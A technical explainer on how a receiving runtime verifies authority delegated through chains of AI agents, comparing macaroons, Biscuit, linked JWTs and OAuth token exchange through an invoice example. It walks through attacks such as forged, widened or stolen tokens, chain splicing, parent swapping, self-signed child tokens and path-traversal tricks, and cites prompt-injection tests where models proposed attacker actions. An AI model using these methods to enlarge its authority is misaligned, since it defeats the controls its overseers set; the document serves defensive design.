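# Verifying Delegated Authority Between AI Agents on Different Runtimes: Signed Chains, Authority State and Hardware Attestation

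## The question a receiving runtime must answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out, for instance by querying a database or sending an email. For a large job, an orchestrating agent usually divides the work among sub-agents, which may delegate parts of it further. Each delegating agent must pass on some authority with the work, since a sub-agent cannot total a company's invoices without permission to read them. An agent's runtime is the process, container or virtual machine, with its supporting software, in which the agent executes. When a runtime receives a request from another runtime, with permissions that have passed through several agents, it must decide whether to act on the request.

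The difficulty of that decision depends mostly on what the two sides share. *Introduction to A2A*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), distinguishes local sub-agents from remote agents. A local sub-agent runs in the same application process as its parent and exchanges data with it directly in memory. A remote agent is a separate service reached over a network, and another company may operate it. A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is an open protocol for messages between such services. According to *agent to agent*, Microsoft's guide to the protocol, the caller receives the remote agent's responses but none of its internal reasoning.

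When agents run inside one process, a single monitor can check every action before it happens. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) implements such a monitor outside the language model. It keeps a table in which each row records who holds a grant, which earlier grant it came from, how many further handovers remain, and whether anyone has revoked it. An agent holds only an identifier that points to a row. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor looks up the row and confirms that this agent holds the grant, that the action fits the permitted purposes, operations, data and destinations, and that every earlier grant in the chain is still active. The lookup takes one or two microseconds. In tests with planted malicious instructions, two open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every such proposal. Any correct monitor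 would have done so, because the tests were designed so that these proposals fell outside the grants, but the result shows that the check works however badly the model behaves.

In a process like that, an agent cannot forge a grant, because a grant is a row that only the monitor writes. The revocation data is current because there is only one copy. These guarantees depend on the attacker being unable to alter the monitor's stored state or take over the process that hosts it, as Tran-Truong and colleagues state. They also state that the monitor controls only the events that pass through it. An agent in someone else's cloud is therefore outside its control, and the service that this agent calls cannot read the monitor's table and would have little reason to trust a copy. Other designs have the same limit. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), for example, leaves delegation across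 independently administered agents and servers to future work.

### Lists, tokens and signatures

Traditionally, the owner of a resource controls access by keeping an access-control list of the people who may use it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes permissions as a grid with a row for each resource and a column for each user. An access-control list is one row and stays with the resource, while a capability is one column, listing what one user may do in a form the user can carry. A capability token is a signed or otherwise unforgeable statement that allows its holder to take specific actions on specific resources.

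Access control lists handle delegation badly. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues) gives an example in which Alice adds Bob to the list for one of her files, and Bob wants Carol's help but cannot edit the list. He can ask Alice and wait, or he can give Carol his password, which is quicker but much less secure. If the file is on another machine, Bob needs an account there before Alice can list him at all. Agents that live for a few seconds make this harder, because somebody would have to create and delete their entries just as quickly. The report proposes asking the requester for proof that the request is authorized, instead of asking "Who are you?"

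Their second complaint about lists is the confused deputy problem. Suppose a compiler runs with Bob's permissions and takes two file names, one to read and one to write. Alice, who may read Bob's billing log but not change it, names the log as the output file. The compiler overwrites it because it uses Bob's permissions rather than Alice's. If Alice had to supply a token that both names a file and grants permission to use it, she would have needed one for writing to the log, which she doesn't have. This protection is weaker if one token covers many files and the user names the file separately.

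Removing a name from an access list takes effect at once, but a token keeps working until whoever checks it learns that it has been revoked. Wei and Xiong (2026) observe in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that authority is also easier to pass on than to narrow. Narrowing authority when delegating it, so that the child token permits no more than its parent, is called attenuation. Current agent protocols do not provide attenuation by themselves. An A2A agent, for example, can publish a signed card that states who it claims to be, but Wei and Xiong note that the card does not limit the authority another agent passes to it.

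Three cryptographic tools make tokens hard to fake. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one digit of the message produces a very different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two messages that share a hash. Anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash shows that two copies agree but not who wrote them.

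A message authentication code uses a secret key *k* shared by the sender and receiver. The sender attaches a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) to the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes the tag to see whether it matches. This is fast, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so an outside service that held the key protecting a company's grants could write itself new grants.

Public-key signatures remove that symmetry. The signer has a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. Only the holder of *sk* can compute the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), but anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) to check whether *s* is valid for *m*. Signatures take more computation than keyed hashes, and Bucci and colleagues suggest keyed hashes where that difference matters. With signatures, an organization can check another's grants without being able to issue them, which is useful when the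 two do not trust each other.

### Maya's invoices

Maya works for a company that uses an invoice service, R, run by another organization. The company grants an orchestrating agent, A, the right to read invoices on Maya's behalf. A hands part of the job to agent B, which runs in a container on a rented cloud machine. B hands a smaller part to agent C, which runs at a different cloud provider. Each step produces a signed token, and the three tokens form a delegation chain that starts from the company's root grant.

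| Token | Issued by | Holder | Rows per query | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root grant | Maya's company | A | 5,000 | 12:00 |
| First delegation | A | B | 1,000 | 11:30 |
| Second delegation | B | C | 200 | 11:10 |

The root grant also allows ten calls in total. Neither delegation sets its own call limit, so every call under the chain counts toward those ten. Separate allowances would not limit the task as a whole. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents each permitted one purchase will buy two things. At 11:05, C sends R a query for 150 invoices, with the three tokens attached. The numbers appear to be within the limits, but R still has five things to find out, and a wrong answer to each would help a different attacker.

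1. Is the chain genuine? A forger has no grant and invents one, or takes C's real token and changes 200 rows to 20,000.
2. Did any step widen the grant? A greedy intermediary needs no forgery. B has a real signing key, and the signature mathematics does not stop B from signing a token that gives C 3,000 rows until 11:50, although B itself has only 1,000 rows until 11:30.
3. Is C the intended holder? A token thief copies all three tokens from a log file and presents them unchanged. The theft pays off if they are bearer tokens, which work for whoever shows them.
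4. Are the grants still in force? Suppose Maya's company revoked B's grant at 11:02. The tokens look exactly as they did before, since the revocation exists only as a record in some database. A host that alters stored state can put back the 11:00 copy of that database, or set the count of used calls from ten to zero.
5. Was the software that issued the grants intact? A dishonest cloud operator controls the machine underneath B's container. The operator can copy B's signing key out of memory, or replace B's program with one that signs whatever the operator likes, and the resulting signatures are perfectly valid.

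It helps to treat these questions separately, because a good answer to one is no evidence about the others. The thief's chain, for example, is genuine, properly narrowed and unrevoked. Rampalli (2026), in *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation*, argues similarly that the final decision needs every check to pass, but that possession of a key and delegated authority are separate inputs that fail in different ways. A service that combines them into a single "valid token" check cannot tell a stolen credential from one that claims too much authority.

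### What Reece's draft requires

In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) lists ten requirements for any system that serves a receiving runtime in R's position, and deliberately proposes no mechanism. The list is best read as one informed practitioner's view of the problem. The document is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Reece addresses it to the IETF working group on workload identity (cryptographic identity for running software), but the group has not adopted it, and it expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it. Reece also has a pending patent application on authorizing the actions of computational agents, and in *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (2026) ties the application to the draft's requirements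 section and offers royalty-free licences.

Much of Reece's list matches R's questions. Each step must pass on a subset of the authority before it, and R must be able to confirm this from the tokens alone, without relying on the issuer's good policy. R must also be able to confirm that the presenter controls the key to which the authority belongs, authenticate revocation data offline, and limit the age of that data. Reece also requires the chain to carry the identity of the person on whose behalf the agents act, in a form that no intermediary can change undetected. An action needs both the agent's authority and that person's own entitlement. For example, C may be allowed to read invoices in general while Maya has no right to see the payroll department's. The list also includes compatibility with existing formats and tamper-evident records that the separate organizations can later join into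 one account.

The longest requirement covers actions that need a human decision at the time, such as a large payment. The approval must match that exact action and work only once. A refused attempt must not use it up, because otherwise an attacker could use up a manager's approvals by submitting requests that almost match them.

None of the ten covers whether the software behind a signing key was intact. Hardware attestation, a processor's signed evidence about the software it has loaded, might fill that gap. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes a system called Omega that treats every agent, model and tool as untrusted until it passes attestation. Reece also explicitly sets aside two problems. An agent may misuse authority that it legitimately holds, for instance after prompt injection, where text planted in a document steers the model.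 Or it may have ambient authority, such as Maya's own saved password for R, and never need the tokens. In that case, a successful check of the chain shows that the delegation was valid, but not whether it governed what the agent did.

The most consequential requirement is that R can decide without calling Maya's company at the moment of the request, using the tokens it receives and the keys and revocation data it has already stored. Reece gives three reasons. Calling takes time, makes R depend on another organization's servers, and reveals to that organization each time and place its agent's authority is used. The drawback is that R's information may be stale. If R last fetched revocations at 11:00, its data at 11:05 will not show that the company cut B off at 11:02. A ten-minute limit on staleness lets C's query through. A two-minute limit stops it, but would also stop an honest C on a day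 when nobody had revoked anything. Reece requires R to be able to refuse when its data is too old, but lets R set the limit.

Subramanian and Sengupta disagree, arguing that networks are everywhere, so an online check of each token is usually worth the delay. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Reece requires only that R be able to decide offline, and R can still check online before a risky action. Delay also seems the weakest of the three reasons for deciding offline when an agent already spends seconds waiting on a language model. The other two, dependence on a stranger's servers and continual disclosure of who does what, are harder to dismiss.

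With or without a call, R needs the right public key for Maya's company. Reece splits this into two problems, acquisition and binding. Acquisition means obtaining a candidate key, perhaps from a standard address on the company's website, and shared infrastructure can solve it completely. Binding means knowing that the key belongs to the real company. A forger who registers a domain one letter away from the company's can publish a key there, sign a root grant with it, and pass every signature check. However R fetches the key, some first step has to tie it to the organization. That step is needed only once, because the company can then sign each new key with the old one.

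The IETF's adopted work does not close this gap either. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) requires a secure way to map an organization's domain to its keys but leaves the method out of scope. Rampalli compared two proposed mechanisms with Reece's first nine requirements and concludes that the mechanisms can be good enough for low-stakes actions, but that first contact between strangers remains an open problem for high-stakes ones. Even if the key is installed at R in advance, someone must still verify at installation that it belongs to the organization.

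If Maya's company is an existing customer, R could have recorded the company's key when the company opened its account, much as Subramanian and Sengupta expect banks to register their users' keys. R has no such record for A, B or C, so it can learn about their keys only from the chain.

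## What a chain of signatures proves

A delegation chain is authentic if it meets two conditions. The issuer condition requires that the party entitled to issue each token issued it. The parent condition requires that each token after the first belong to one particular parent token. Call the tokens T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, where T₀ is the root grant. Only the organization that owns the authority may issue T₀, and only the holder of Tᵢ₋₁ may issue Tᵢ. In Maya's chain, the company must have signed T₀, A must have signed T₁, and B must have signed T₂. T₂ must also belong to the grant that A gave B for this job, even if B holds other grants that would cover the same invoices.

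A valid signature shows only that some key signed some bytes. The token format and the checking rules have to establish that the right key signed and that the token is linked to the right parent, and existing designs differ in how much of this they establish.

### Permissions attached to keys

Chains of signed permissions are older than AI agents. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, traces them back to SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, which Carl Ellison and five co-authors described in 1999 in an IETF document, *SPKI Certificate Theory*. Most certificates tie a key to a name, such as a website's address. An SPKI authorization certificate ties a permission directly to a key. It has five fields: the issuer's key I, the key S that receives the permission, a yes-or-no flag D for whether S may pass the permission on, the permission P itself, and the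 validity period V. A verifier can merge two certificates into one:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, P₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, P₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, P₁ ∩ P₂, V₁ ∩ V₂), provided that S₁ = I₂ and D₁ = yes

The symbol ∩ stands for whatever both sides allow. Suppose the company's certificate gives A's key 5,000 rows until 12:00, and A's certificate gives B's key 1,000 rows until 11:30. Because A's key received the company's permission and also signed the second certificate, the verifier can conclude that the company allows B's key 1,000 rows until 11:30. It then combines this result with B's certificate for C in the same way.

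The requirement that S₁ = I₂ is the issuer condition. SPKI has no parent condition, because its certificates refer to keys, not to other certificates. So if two certificates give permissions to B's key, B's certificate for C can follow either one in a chain.

### Macaroons, Biscuit and linked tokens

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, argued that flexible credentials of this sort had not caught on because they were too hard to deploy, too complicated or too slow. Their alternative needs only message authentication codes. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier for the grant. Each later restriction, or caveat, goes through the same function:

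t₀ = MAC(*k*, identifier)

tᵢ = MAC(tᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The tag from each step becomes the key for the next. When A delegates to B, it adds the caveat "at most 1,000 rows, before 11:30", computes t₁, and passes on the identifier, the caveat and t₁, but not t₀. B adds its own caveat for C and passes on t₂, but not t₁. To remove B's caveat, C would need t₁, which nobody can feasibly compute from t₂. C can add more caveats, but each is a further condition a request must meet, so the grant can only shrink. Birgisson and colleagues describe the result as about as efficient as a web cookie, with flexibility that rivals SPKI's.

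To check a macaroon, R has to recompute every tag from *k*, and with *k* it could also forge grants. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this risk as one of the motives for a newer token format. The problem goes away if R itself issues the root grant, because R already has *k*, but a second invoice service would still need *k* to check the token. A macaroon also doesn't record who added each caveat. Anyone who has t₁ can compute t₂, so a thief's caveat looks the same as B's.

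Biscuit replaces the tags with public-key signatures. Each block of restrictions carries the public key that will verify the next block. In outline, with ‖ for joining two strings:

s₀ = Sign(sk₀, block₀ ‖ pk₁)

s₁ = Sign(sk₁, block₁ ‖ pk₂)

s₂ = Sign(sk₂, block₂ ‖ pk₃)

Here sk₀ is the company's long-term private key, and the other keys are throwaway pairs, each used for one handover. The company gives A the first block and sk₁. A writes block₁, generates a new pair, signs with sk₁, and gives B both blocks, both signatures and sk₂. B does the same for C, who ends up with sk₃. R needs only the company's public key to check the token. It verifies s₀, takes pk₁ from the verified block, uses pk₁ to verify s₁, and continues along the chain. It then checks that the last private key matches pk₃. C cannot drop block₂ to regain B's 1,000 rows, because a token that stops at block₁ must come with sk₂,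 which C never received. A holder can also seal a Biscuit by replacing the last private key with a signature, so that nobody can extend the token.

R can check a Biscuit without being able to forge one. But the throwaway keys do little to identify the people or agents who used them. The signature s₂ shows that whoever had sk₂ wrote block₂, but nothing ties sk₂ to B, and the holder should delete it after use. A block can also carry a signature from an outside party, but the format does not require one.

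Several proposals from 2026 use linked JSON web tokens (JWTs). A JWT has three parts: a header that specifies the signature algorithm, a payload of named fields called claims, and a signature over both. JWTs are common in OAuth, the framework that many websites use to give one application limited access to an account in another. In a linked chain, every delegation is a complete JWT. The parent token identifies its holder's key, the holder signs the child token with that key, and the child contains a hash of the parent. An agent can use the same key for many delegations, so its signatures are easier to attribute than signatures made with a throwaway key.

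| Construction | What R needs to check it | What ties a step to its parent | Who can write the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The issuer's secret key | The parent's tag is the key for the child's tag | Anyone with the parent's tag |
| Biscuit | The issuer's public key | The parent block contains the child's public key | Anyone with the matching throwaway key |
| Linked JWTs | The issuer's public key | The child contains a hash of the parent | The holder of the key that the parent identifies, if R checks this |

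None of the agent-specific JWT chains is a standard yet. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a July 2026 draft, reports that it is one of several dozen individual IETF drafts on agent identity or delegation.

### Why OAuth's actor claim enforces nothing

OAuth does have a finished standard for delegation, Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. An agent sends an authorization server two tokens. The subject token identifies the person the work is for, and the actor token identifies the agent that will do it. The server returns a new token with an "act" claim that names the current actor and nests any earlier actors inside. In Maya's case, the token would name Maya as the subject and C as the current actor, with B nested inside C's entry and A inside B's.

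R cannot use this as a delegation chain, although it looks like one. RFC 8693 tells services to decide access using only the top-level claims and the current actor, and calls the earlier actors "informational only". The nested entries do not show what A or B was allowed to do, so R cannot compare their permissions. A and B have not signed the entries either. The only signature is the server's, over the finished token. A server that takes part in every handover can check the limits itself, and in a later version of the draft Asor accepts that hashes of parent tokens are redundant in that arrangement. R still has to trust the server's account of the history.

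*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) shows how that history can be false even if the server is honest. Suppose agent X works for Alice and holds a token issued for that work, while agent N works only for Bob. X gets N's credential, perhaps from a shared log, and submits it to the server with Alice's token. Both are valid, and RFC 8693 does not require the server to check that they come from the same job. The server therefore signs a token showing that X delegated to N and that N is acting for Alice. In one of Chhaya's examples, a routine software release appears to have delegated work to an agent that can roll back live systems, although that agent was authorized only for emergencies with extra approvals.

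Chhaya argues that people will use the "informational" entries even if a service that relies on them is breaking the rules. In an audit, for example, a false record can blame the wrong party. This seems right when the credential is stolen. The attack is less convincing when N willingly gives X its credential, because X has then in effect delegated to N, perhaps against the company's policy, and the token records that fairly accurately. An optional "may_act" claim lets Alice's token list the agents that may act under it. This would stop X from bringing in an unlisted agent, but would not show that a listed agent's credential came from the right job.

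### The eight checks on Maya's chain

Asor's draft, first published in August 2026, uses linked JWTs and lets R check the whole chain without calling an authorization server. Each token lists permitted actions and limits, an expiry time, and a "cnf" (confirmation) claim with a hash of its holder's public key. A depth number gives the token's position, and the root sets the maximum length of the chain. Every token except the root also has a parent hash:

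par_hashᵢ = SHA-256(headerᵢ₋₁ ‖ "." ‖ payloadᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes as input the parent's header and payload exactly as the parent's issuer encoded them. This avoids disputes over whether two JSON texts with different spacing are the same token.

Suppose Maya's company allows a chain of up to three tokens. At 11:05, R receives T₀, T₁ and T₂ with C's query for 150 invoices. R already has the company's public key. R runs eight checks in order and refuses the request as soon as one fails.

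1. **Signatures.** R verifies the signatures on all three tokens. T₀ must verify under the company's key.
2. **Parents.** R hashes T₀ and compares the result with the parent hash in T₁. It then hashes T₁ and compares that with the parent hash in T₂.
3. **Length.** The depth numbers must read 0, 1 and 2, and the last must be below the root's maximum of 3.
4. **Authority.** T₁'s 1,000 rows are within T₀'s 5,000, and T₂'s 200 are within T₁'s 1,000. Both delegations must also repeat the root's limit of ten calls, because Asor treats a missing limit as no limit.
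5. **Time.** 11:05 is before all three expiry times, and no token outlasts its parent.
6. **Holder.** C proves, for this request, that it has the private key that matches the hash in T₂.
7. **Revocation.** R looks up the tokens in its stored revocation data. Its copy from 11:00 shows no problem.
8. **Action.** The query for 150 invoices is within T₂'s limit of 200 rows.

The parent condition depends on the second check. Suppose B also holds a token U₁ for a year-end audit. U₁ allows 4,000 rows until 15:00 under a separate root grant, U₀. C saw both audit tokens in an earlier job. At 11:02 the company revokes T₁, and C's chain stops working once R learns of this. C therefore discards T₀ and T₁ and presents U₀, U₁ and T₂.

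Without the parent hash, this chain would pass, because B signed T₂, U₁ identifies B as its holder, the depth numbers are right, T₂'s limits are within U₁'s, and nobody has revoked the audit grant. With the hash, R finds that the hash of U₁ does not match the one in T₂ and rejects the chain. C cannot change the hash in T₂ without invalidating B's signature, and cannot feasibly construct another token with the same hash as T₁.

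Asor describes the danger as attaching a child to a broader parent. A broader parent alone doesn't help C, because the eighth check still limits C to the 200 rows in T₂. It would help if B had carelessly signed a token for 3,000 rows, which would exceed the limit in T₁ but not the one in U₁. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, gives the more general reason for the hash. Even if the two parents allow exactly the same actions, swapping them changes which task, approvals and revocations the child depends on.

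### A child with a stranger's signature

The first check requires T₀ to verify under the company's key but does not specify the keys for T₁ and T₂. A programmer could follow the wording exactly and still take each of those keys from the token's own header, where the JWT format allows the signer to put one.

C could then give itself more authority. It already has T₀ and T₁, because it must send them to R with each request. It writes a new token for 1,000 rows until 11:30, enters its own key as the holder's, adds the hash of T₁, and signs the token itself. The signature is valid under C's key. The hash is correct, since anyone can compute it. The depth, limits and times are all within bounds, C can prove that it has the holder's key, and the token is on no revocation list because C has just created it. R releases 1,000 rows. C could also attach the new token directly to T₀ and get 5,000 rows.

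An outsider who copied T₀ from a log could do the same. Holder binding ties a token to a key so that a copy is useless to a thief, but it gives no protection here because the thief can name a new key. Attenuation doesn't help either, because every agent that sees the root grant can claim all of it.

To fix this, the verifier must also check that, for every *i* > 0, the signature on Tᵢ verifies under the key that Tᵢ₋₁ assigns to its holder. C's new token would then need B's signature, or A's if C attached it to T₀. This is SPKI's requirement that S₁ = I₂, in a different format. The parent hash cannot replace this check, because it shows which parent the child's author chose but not whether the author had the right to choose it.

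Version 01 of the draft, which Asor released in September 2026, adds stricter rules for JSON encoding, exact rules for naming permissions and a way to express minimum values, but it leaves the first check unchanged. Both versions come with test chains that a correct program must reject. The descriptions of these tests include widened permissions and swapped parents, but not a child signed by a stranger. Asor's own software may well make the missing check, and a careful programmer would probably add it. But a specification is meant to ensure that independent programs accept the same chains, and two programs that both follow the eight steps could disagree about a chain with such a child.

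The repair would fit the existing format. Because "cnf" contains only a hash of the holder's key, the child could carry the signer's full public key in its header. R would hash that key, check that the hash matches the parent's "cnf" claim, and only then use the key to verify the signature.

### Designs that require the delegator's signature

Niyikiza's draft, published two months before Asor's, already includes the rule. Each token contains its holder's full public key, and the child token's signature must verify under that key. The child's issuer field must also match the key's fingerprint. R needs only the company's public key in advance, because it finds A's key in T₀ and B's in T₁. The open-source library from Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, includes a test that a child's issuer is the parent's holder. Niyikiza also keeps the parent hash, because one agent may hold several compatible grants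 under the same key.

*Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)* (Miller, 2026) achieves much the same result by nesting. Each delegator puts the whole existing chain inside a new token and signs it all, so no separate parent hash is needed. R must verify each layer with the key of the delegator named in it, and the recipient in one layer must be the delegator in the next. But ZTIP identifies agents by name and leaves each deployment to decide how to find their keys. R has no record of A or B, so it would have to establish which key belongs to which agent at every step. When the tokens contain the keys, R has to do this only once, for Maya's company.

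Nesting also makes the chain grow quickly. JWTs encode their contents as web-safe text, which adds about a third to the length, and each new layer encodes everything inside it again. At Miller's recommended maximum of eight layers, the innermost token takes up about 7.5 times its original length, since (4/3)⁷ ≈ 7.5. In a linked chain, each token instead contains a fixed-length hash of its parent.

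*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires the authorization server to sign a record of every delegation and recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. The second signature is meant to stop a compromised server from inventing delegations, but because it is optional, the server can leave it out of the records it invents. R is protected only if it refuses every record that lacks the agent's signature. Liu and colleagues recommend checking both signatures but don't require it, and one of their examples includes a record signed only by the server. A June 2026 draft, *OAuth Delegation Chain*, still makes the delegator's confirmation optional.

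A reasonable argument for this compromise is that a company that already runs an authorization server can add the records without giving every short-lived agent a signing key. But R must then trust the server completely, which is a lot to ask when the server belongs to another organization.

### What AIP's measurements show

Checking a signature at every step could be too slow or make requests too large. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, tested this with the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses a single JWT for direct requests and a Biscuit token for chains. Prakash wrote one version of the protocol in Python and another in Rust, and ran the tests on an Apple M3 Max laptop. Each figure for chains is an average over 100 runs.

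| Delegations after the root | Size, Python (bytes) | Size, Rust (bytes) | Verification, Python (ms) | Verification, Rust (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 | 520 | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 832 | 940 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 1,172 | 1,316 | 0.248 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 1,696 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 1,856 | 2,072 | 0.379 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 2,196 | 2,448 | 0.447 | 0.745 |

An AIP token for Maya's chain of two delegations would take up about 1.2 or 1.3 kilobytes, and R would need less than half a millisecond to check it. After a slightly larger first step, each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. Even five delegations fit easily into the 8 kilobytes that Prakash gives as the usual limit for a web request header.

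Prakash also ran a complete task ten times, with an orchestrating agent and a specialist that both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, delegating and verifying the token took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or about 0.09% of the total, so skipping the signature check would have saved very little time. Everything ran on one machine, so the figures leave out network delays between data centers. But R does its checks locally once it has the necessary keys, and the language model would have to be hundreds of times faster before the cryptography became noticeable.

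The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each:

- using a tool outside the grant
- delegating more often than the root allowed
- presenting an expired token
- checking a token against an unrelated key
- leaving the mandatory description of a delegation's purpose empty
- changing one character of a token

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. A system without signatures rejected none, and ordinary JWTs rejected 400.

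The 600 attempts are six test cases, each run 100 times. A check of this kind should give the same result every time, so the repetitions mostly show that the software is consistent. Ordinary JWTs missed two attacks, excessive delegation and the empty description, and have no rule about either. None of the attacks attached a child token to a different parent or had a stranger issue a child from a copied token. The unrelated-key test comes closest, but it pairs a token with the wrong verification key and does not test whether the signer held the parent token.

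That omission matters because it is unclear how AIP identifies intermediate signers. Prakash writes that each agent signs its delegation with its own key, whereas plain Biscuit uses throwaway keys. In the paper's worked example, the server looks up the root's public key and verifies all the signatures. Prakash does not describe looking up the orchestrator's key, or any other step that would tie the orchestrator's name to the signature on its block.

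### What R still does not know about the signer

If Maya's chain passes every check above, including the rule about who may sign a child token, it proves to R that the private keys of the company, A and B were used to sign these exact tokens, and that each child token belongs to the parent before it. The chain does not prove what software was using B's key when T₂ was signed.

B's program may have decided to give C part of the job, as A expected, or a dishonest cloud operator may have stolen B's key or replaced the program. The resulting token can be identical either way, because a signature is computed from the key and the message, not from the condition of the machine. The issue time can't rule out theft, because the signer writes it and a thief can give a token a date from before the theft.

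Niyikiza accepts that whoever steals a holder's key can use all of that holder's authority until the token expires. The chain stops a thief with B's key from giving anyone more than 1,000 rows or extending the grant past 11:30, but a thief with the company's root key can issue any root grant. In both cases, the signatures R checks would be valid.

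## Checking that no delegation widened the grant

If B signs a token that gives C access to more rows than B has, the signature is still valid and the parent hash still correct. To catch the problem, R has to compare the permissions in the two tokens.

### When one grant is narrower than another

We can treat a grant as the set of all requests it permits. A grant Q is no wider than a grant P, written Q ≤ P, if P permits every request that Q permits. Some pairs of grants can't be ordered this way. For example, a grant of 500 rows until 11:20 and a grant of 300 rows until 11:40 each permit requests that the other doesn't, so a child grant can't expire later than its parent in exchange for covering fewer rows.

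R has to compare every token with its parent. It needs no other comparisons, because if T₂ ≤ T₁ and T₁ ≤ T₀, then T₂ ≤ T₀. If R compared only T₂ with T₀, B could grant C 4,000 rows despite its own limit of 1,000, because the root allows 5,000. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also requires a verifier to check every link, not just the last.

An agent may ask for more than its delegator has. Suppose C asks B for permission to read and delete invoices, 3,000 rows at a time, until 11:20. Call this request Q and B's own grant P. Their greatest lower bound, or meet, is the widest grant that is within both:

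P ∧ Q = (read, min(1,000, 3,000) rows, until min(11:30, 11:20)) = (read, 1,000 rows, until 11:20)

Asor defines attenuation as computing this meet. The result cannot exceed P, whatever C asks for, so a malicious instruction planted in a document cannot get C more authority than B had. It might still get C everything B had, because the meet of P and a request for everything is P, so B still has to decide that 200 rows are enough for the job. R cannot observe how B produced T₂, so it has to check for itself that T₂ ≤ T₁.

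### Three possible tokens for C

R cannot list every possible request, so it compares the terms of the two tokens. In the first version of Asor's draft, the child token's actions and locations must all appear among the parent's. For every limit in the parent, the child must have a matching limit that is at least as strict. The child may lower a maximum, remove permitted values or add forbidden ones, but not the reverse. It must not expire after its parent or allow a longer chain.

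Here are three tokens that B could write for C:

| Token | Action | Location | Rows per query | Total calls | Valid until | R's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own grant | Read | R's invoices | 1,000 | 10 | 11:30 | |
| Valid child | Read | R's invoices | 200 | 10 | 11:10 | Accept |
| Raised limit | Read | R's invoices | 3,000 | 10 | 11:10 | Refuse |
| Omitted limit | Read | R's invoices | (none) | 10 | 11:10 | Refuse |

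B could have omitted the limit by mistake, assuming that C would inherit the 1,000-row maximum. C would inherit it with a macaroon, because R applies every earlier caveat to the request. In Asor's design, R compares the final query with the last token alone, so a missing row limit would let C fetch any number of rows. Asor's rules therefore refuse the child. Programmers can easily miss this case, because a check that rejects a child only when its maximum is higher than the parent's will accept a child with no maximum.

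### When two runtimes read a limit differently

Inside one process, the same program writes and interprets the grants. B and R probably use different software, perhaps from different companies, so they might disagree about which requests a grant permits even if both compare grants correctly.

For example, suppose T₂ limits C to file paths that begin with `/invoices/2026/`, and C asks for `/invoices/2026/../payroll.pdf`. The request begins with the right text, but a file server treats `..` as "go up one folder" and opens `/invoices/payroll.pdf`. Asor's "prefix" limit requires only that the value start with the given text. Niyikiza leaves paths out of the basic set of limits and sketches an extension that resolves the dots before comparing paths.

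Wildcards can cause the same trouble. Asor's first version let each type of permission define its own wildcards, so two programs could reasonably interpret `invoices.*` differently. The September 2026 version replaces actions and locations with a single list of dotted names and defines a single wildcard rule. `invoices.*` now covers `invoices.read` and `invoices.archive.read`, but not `invoices-payroll.read`. A program that removed both the dot and the asterisk, then checked only for the prefix `invoices`, would wrongly accept `invoices-payroll.read`.

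Asor and Niyikiza both use a field called `del_max_depth` to limit the length of the chain, but they interpret its value differently. A value of 3 permits three tokens under Asor's rules, because the last depth number must be below 3, but four under Niyikiza's, where it may equal 3. If R applied Niyikiza's rule to Maya's chain, C could delegate once more than her company intended. A careful program should be able to tell the two formats apart because they label their permissions differently.

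The drafts also differ on added limits. Suppose T₁ limits only the number of rows, and B adds that C may query only one supplier. Asor's rules accept this as narrower, but Niyikiza's reject it. In Niyikiza's design, a token that restricts any argument of a tool forbids all the arguments it doesn't name. The child token would require a supplier argument, which T₁ forbids, so it would not be a subset of T₁. To allow such a limit, Maya's company would have to list the supplier argument in the root grant with a wildcard that accepts any value.

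Both drafts require R to refuse a request if the token contains a restriction R does not recognize. Suppose B limits the countries where C may process the data, and R's software does not support that type of restriction. If R ignored the limit, C would get more authority than B granted, and probably nobody would notice. A refusal is visible, but it also stops an honest C from working until R updates its software or B issues a different token.

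In Niyikiza's draft, this rule applies only inside the part of the token that lists permissions. R must ignore unfamiliar fields elsewhere, so an "EU only" limit that B writes in a separate field of its own has no effect. Reece is similarly strict about human approvals. Verification fails if the match between the approved action and the requested one is incomplete or ambiguous.

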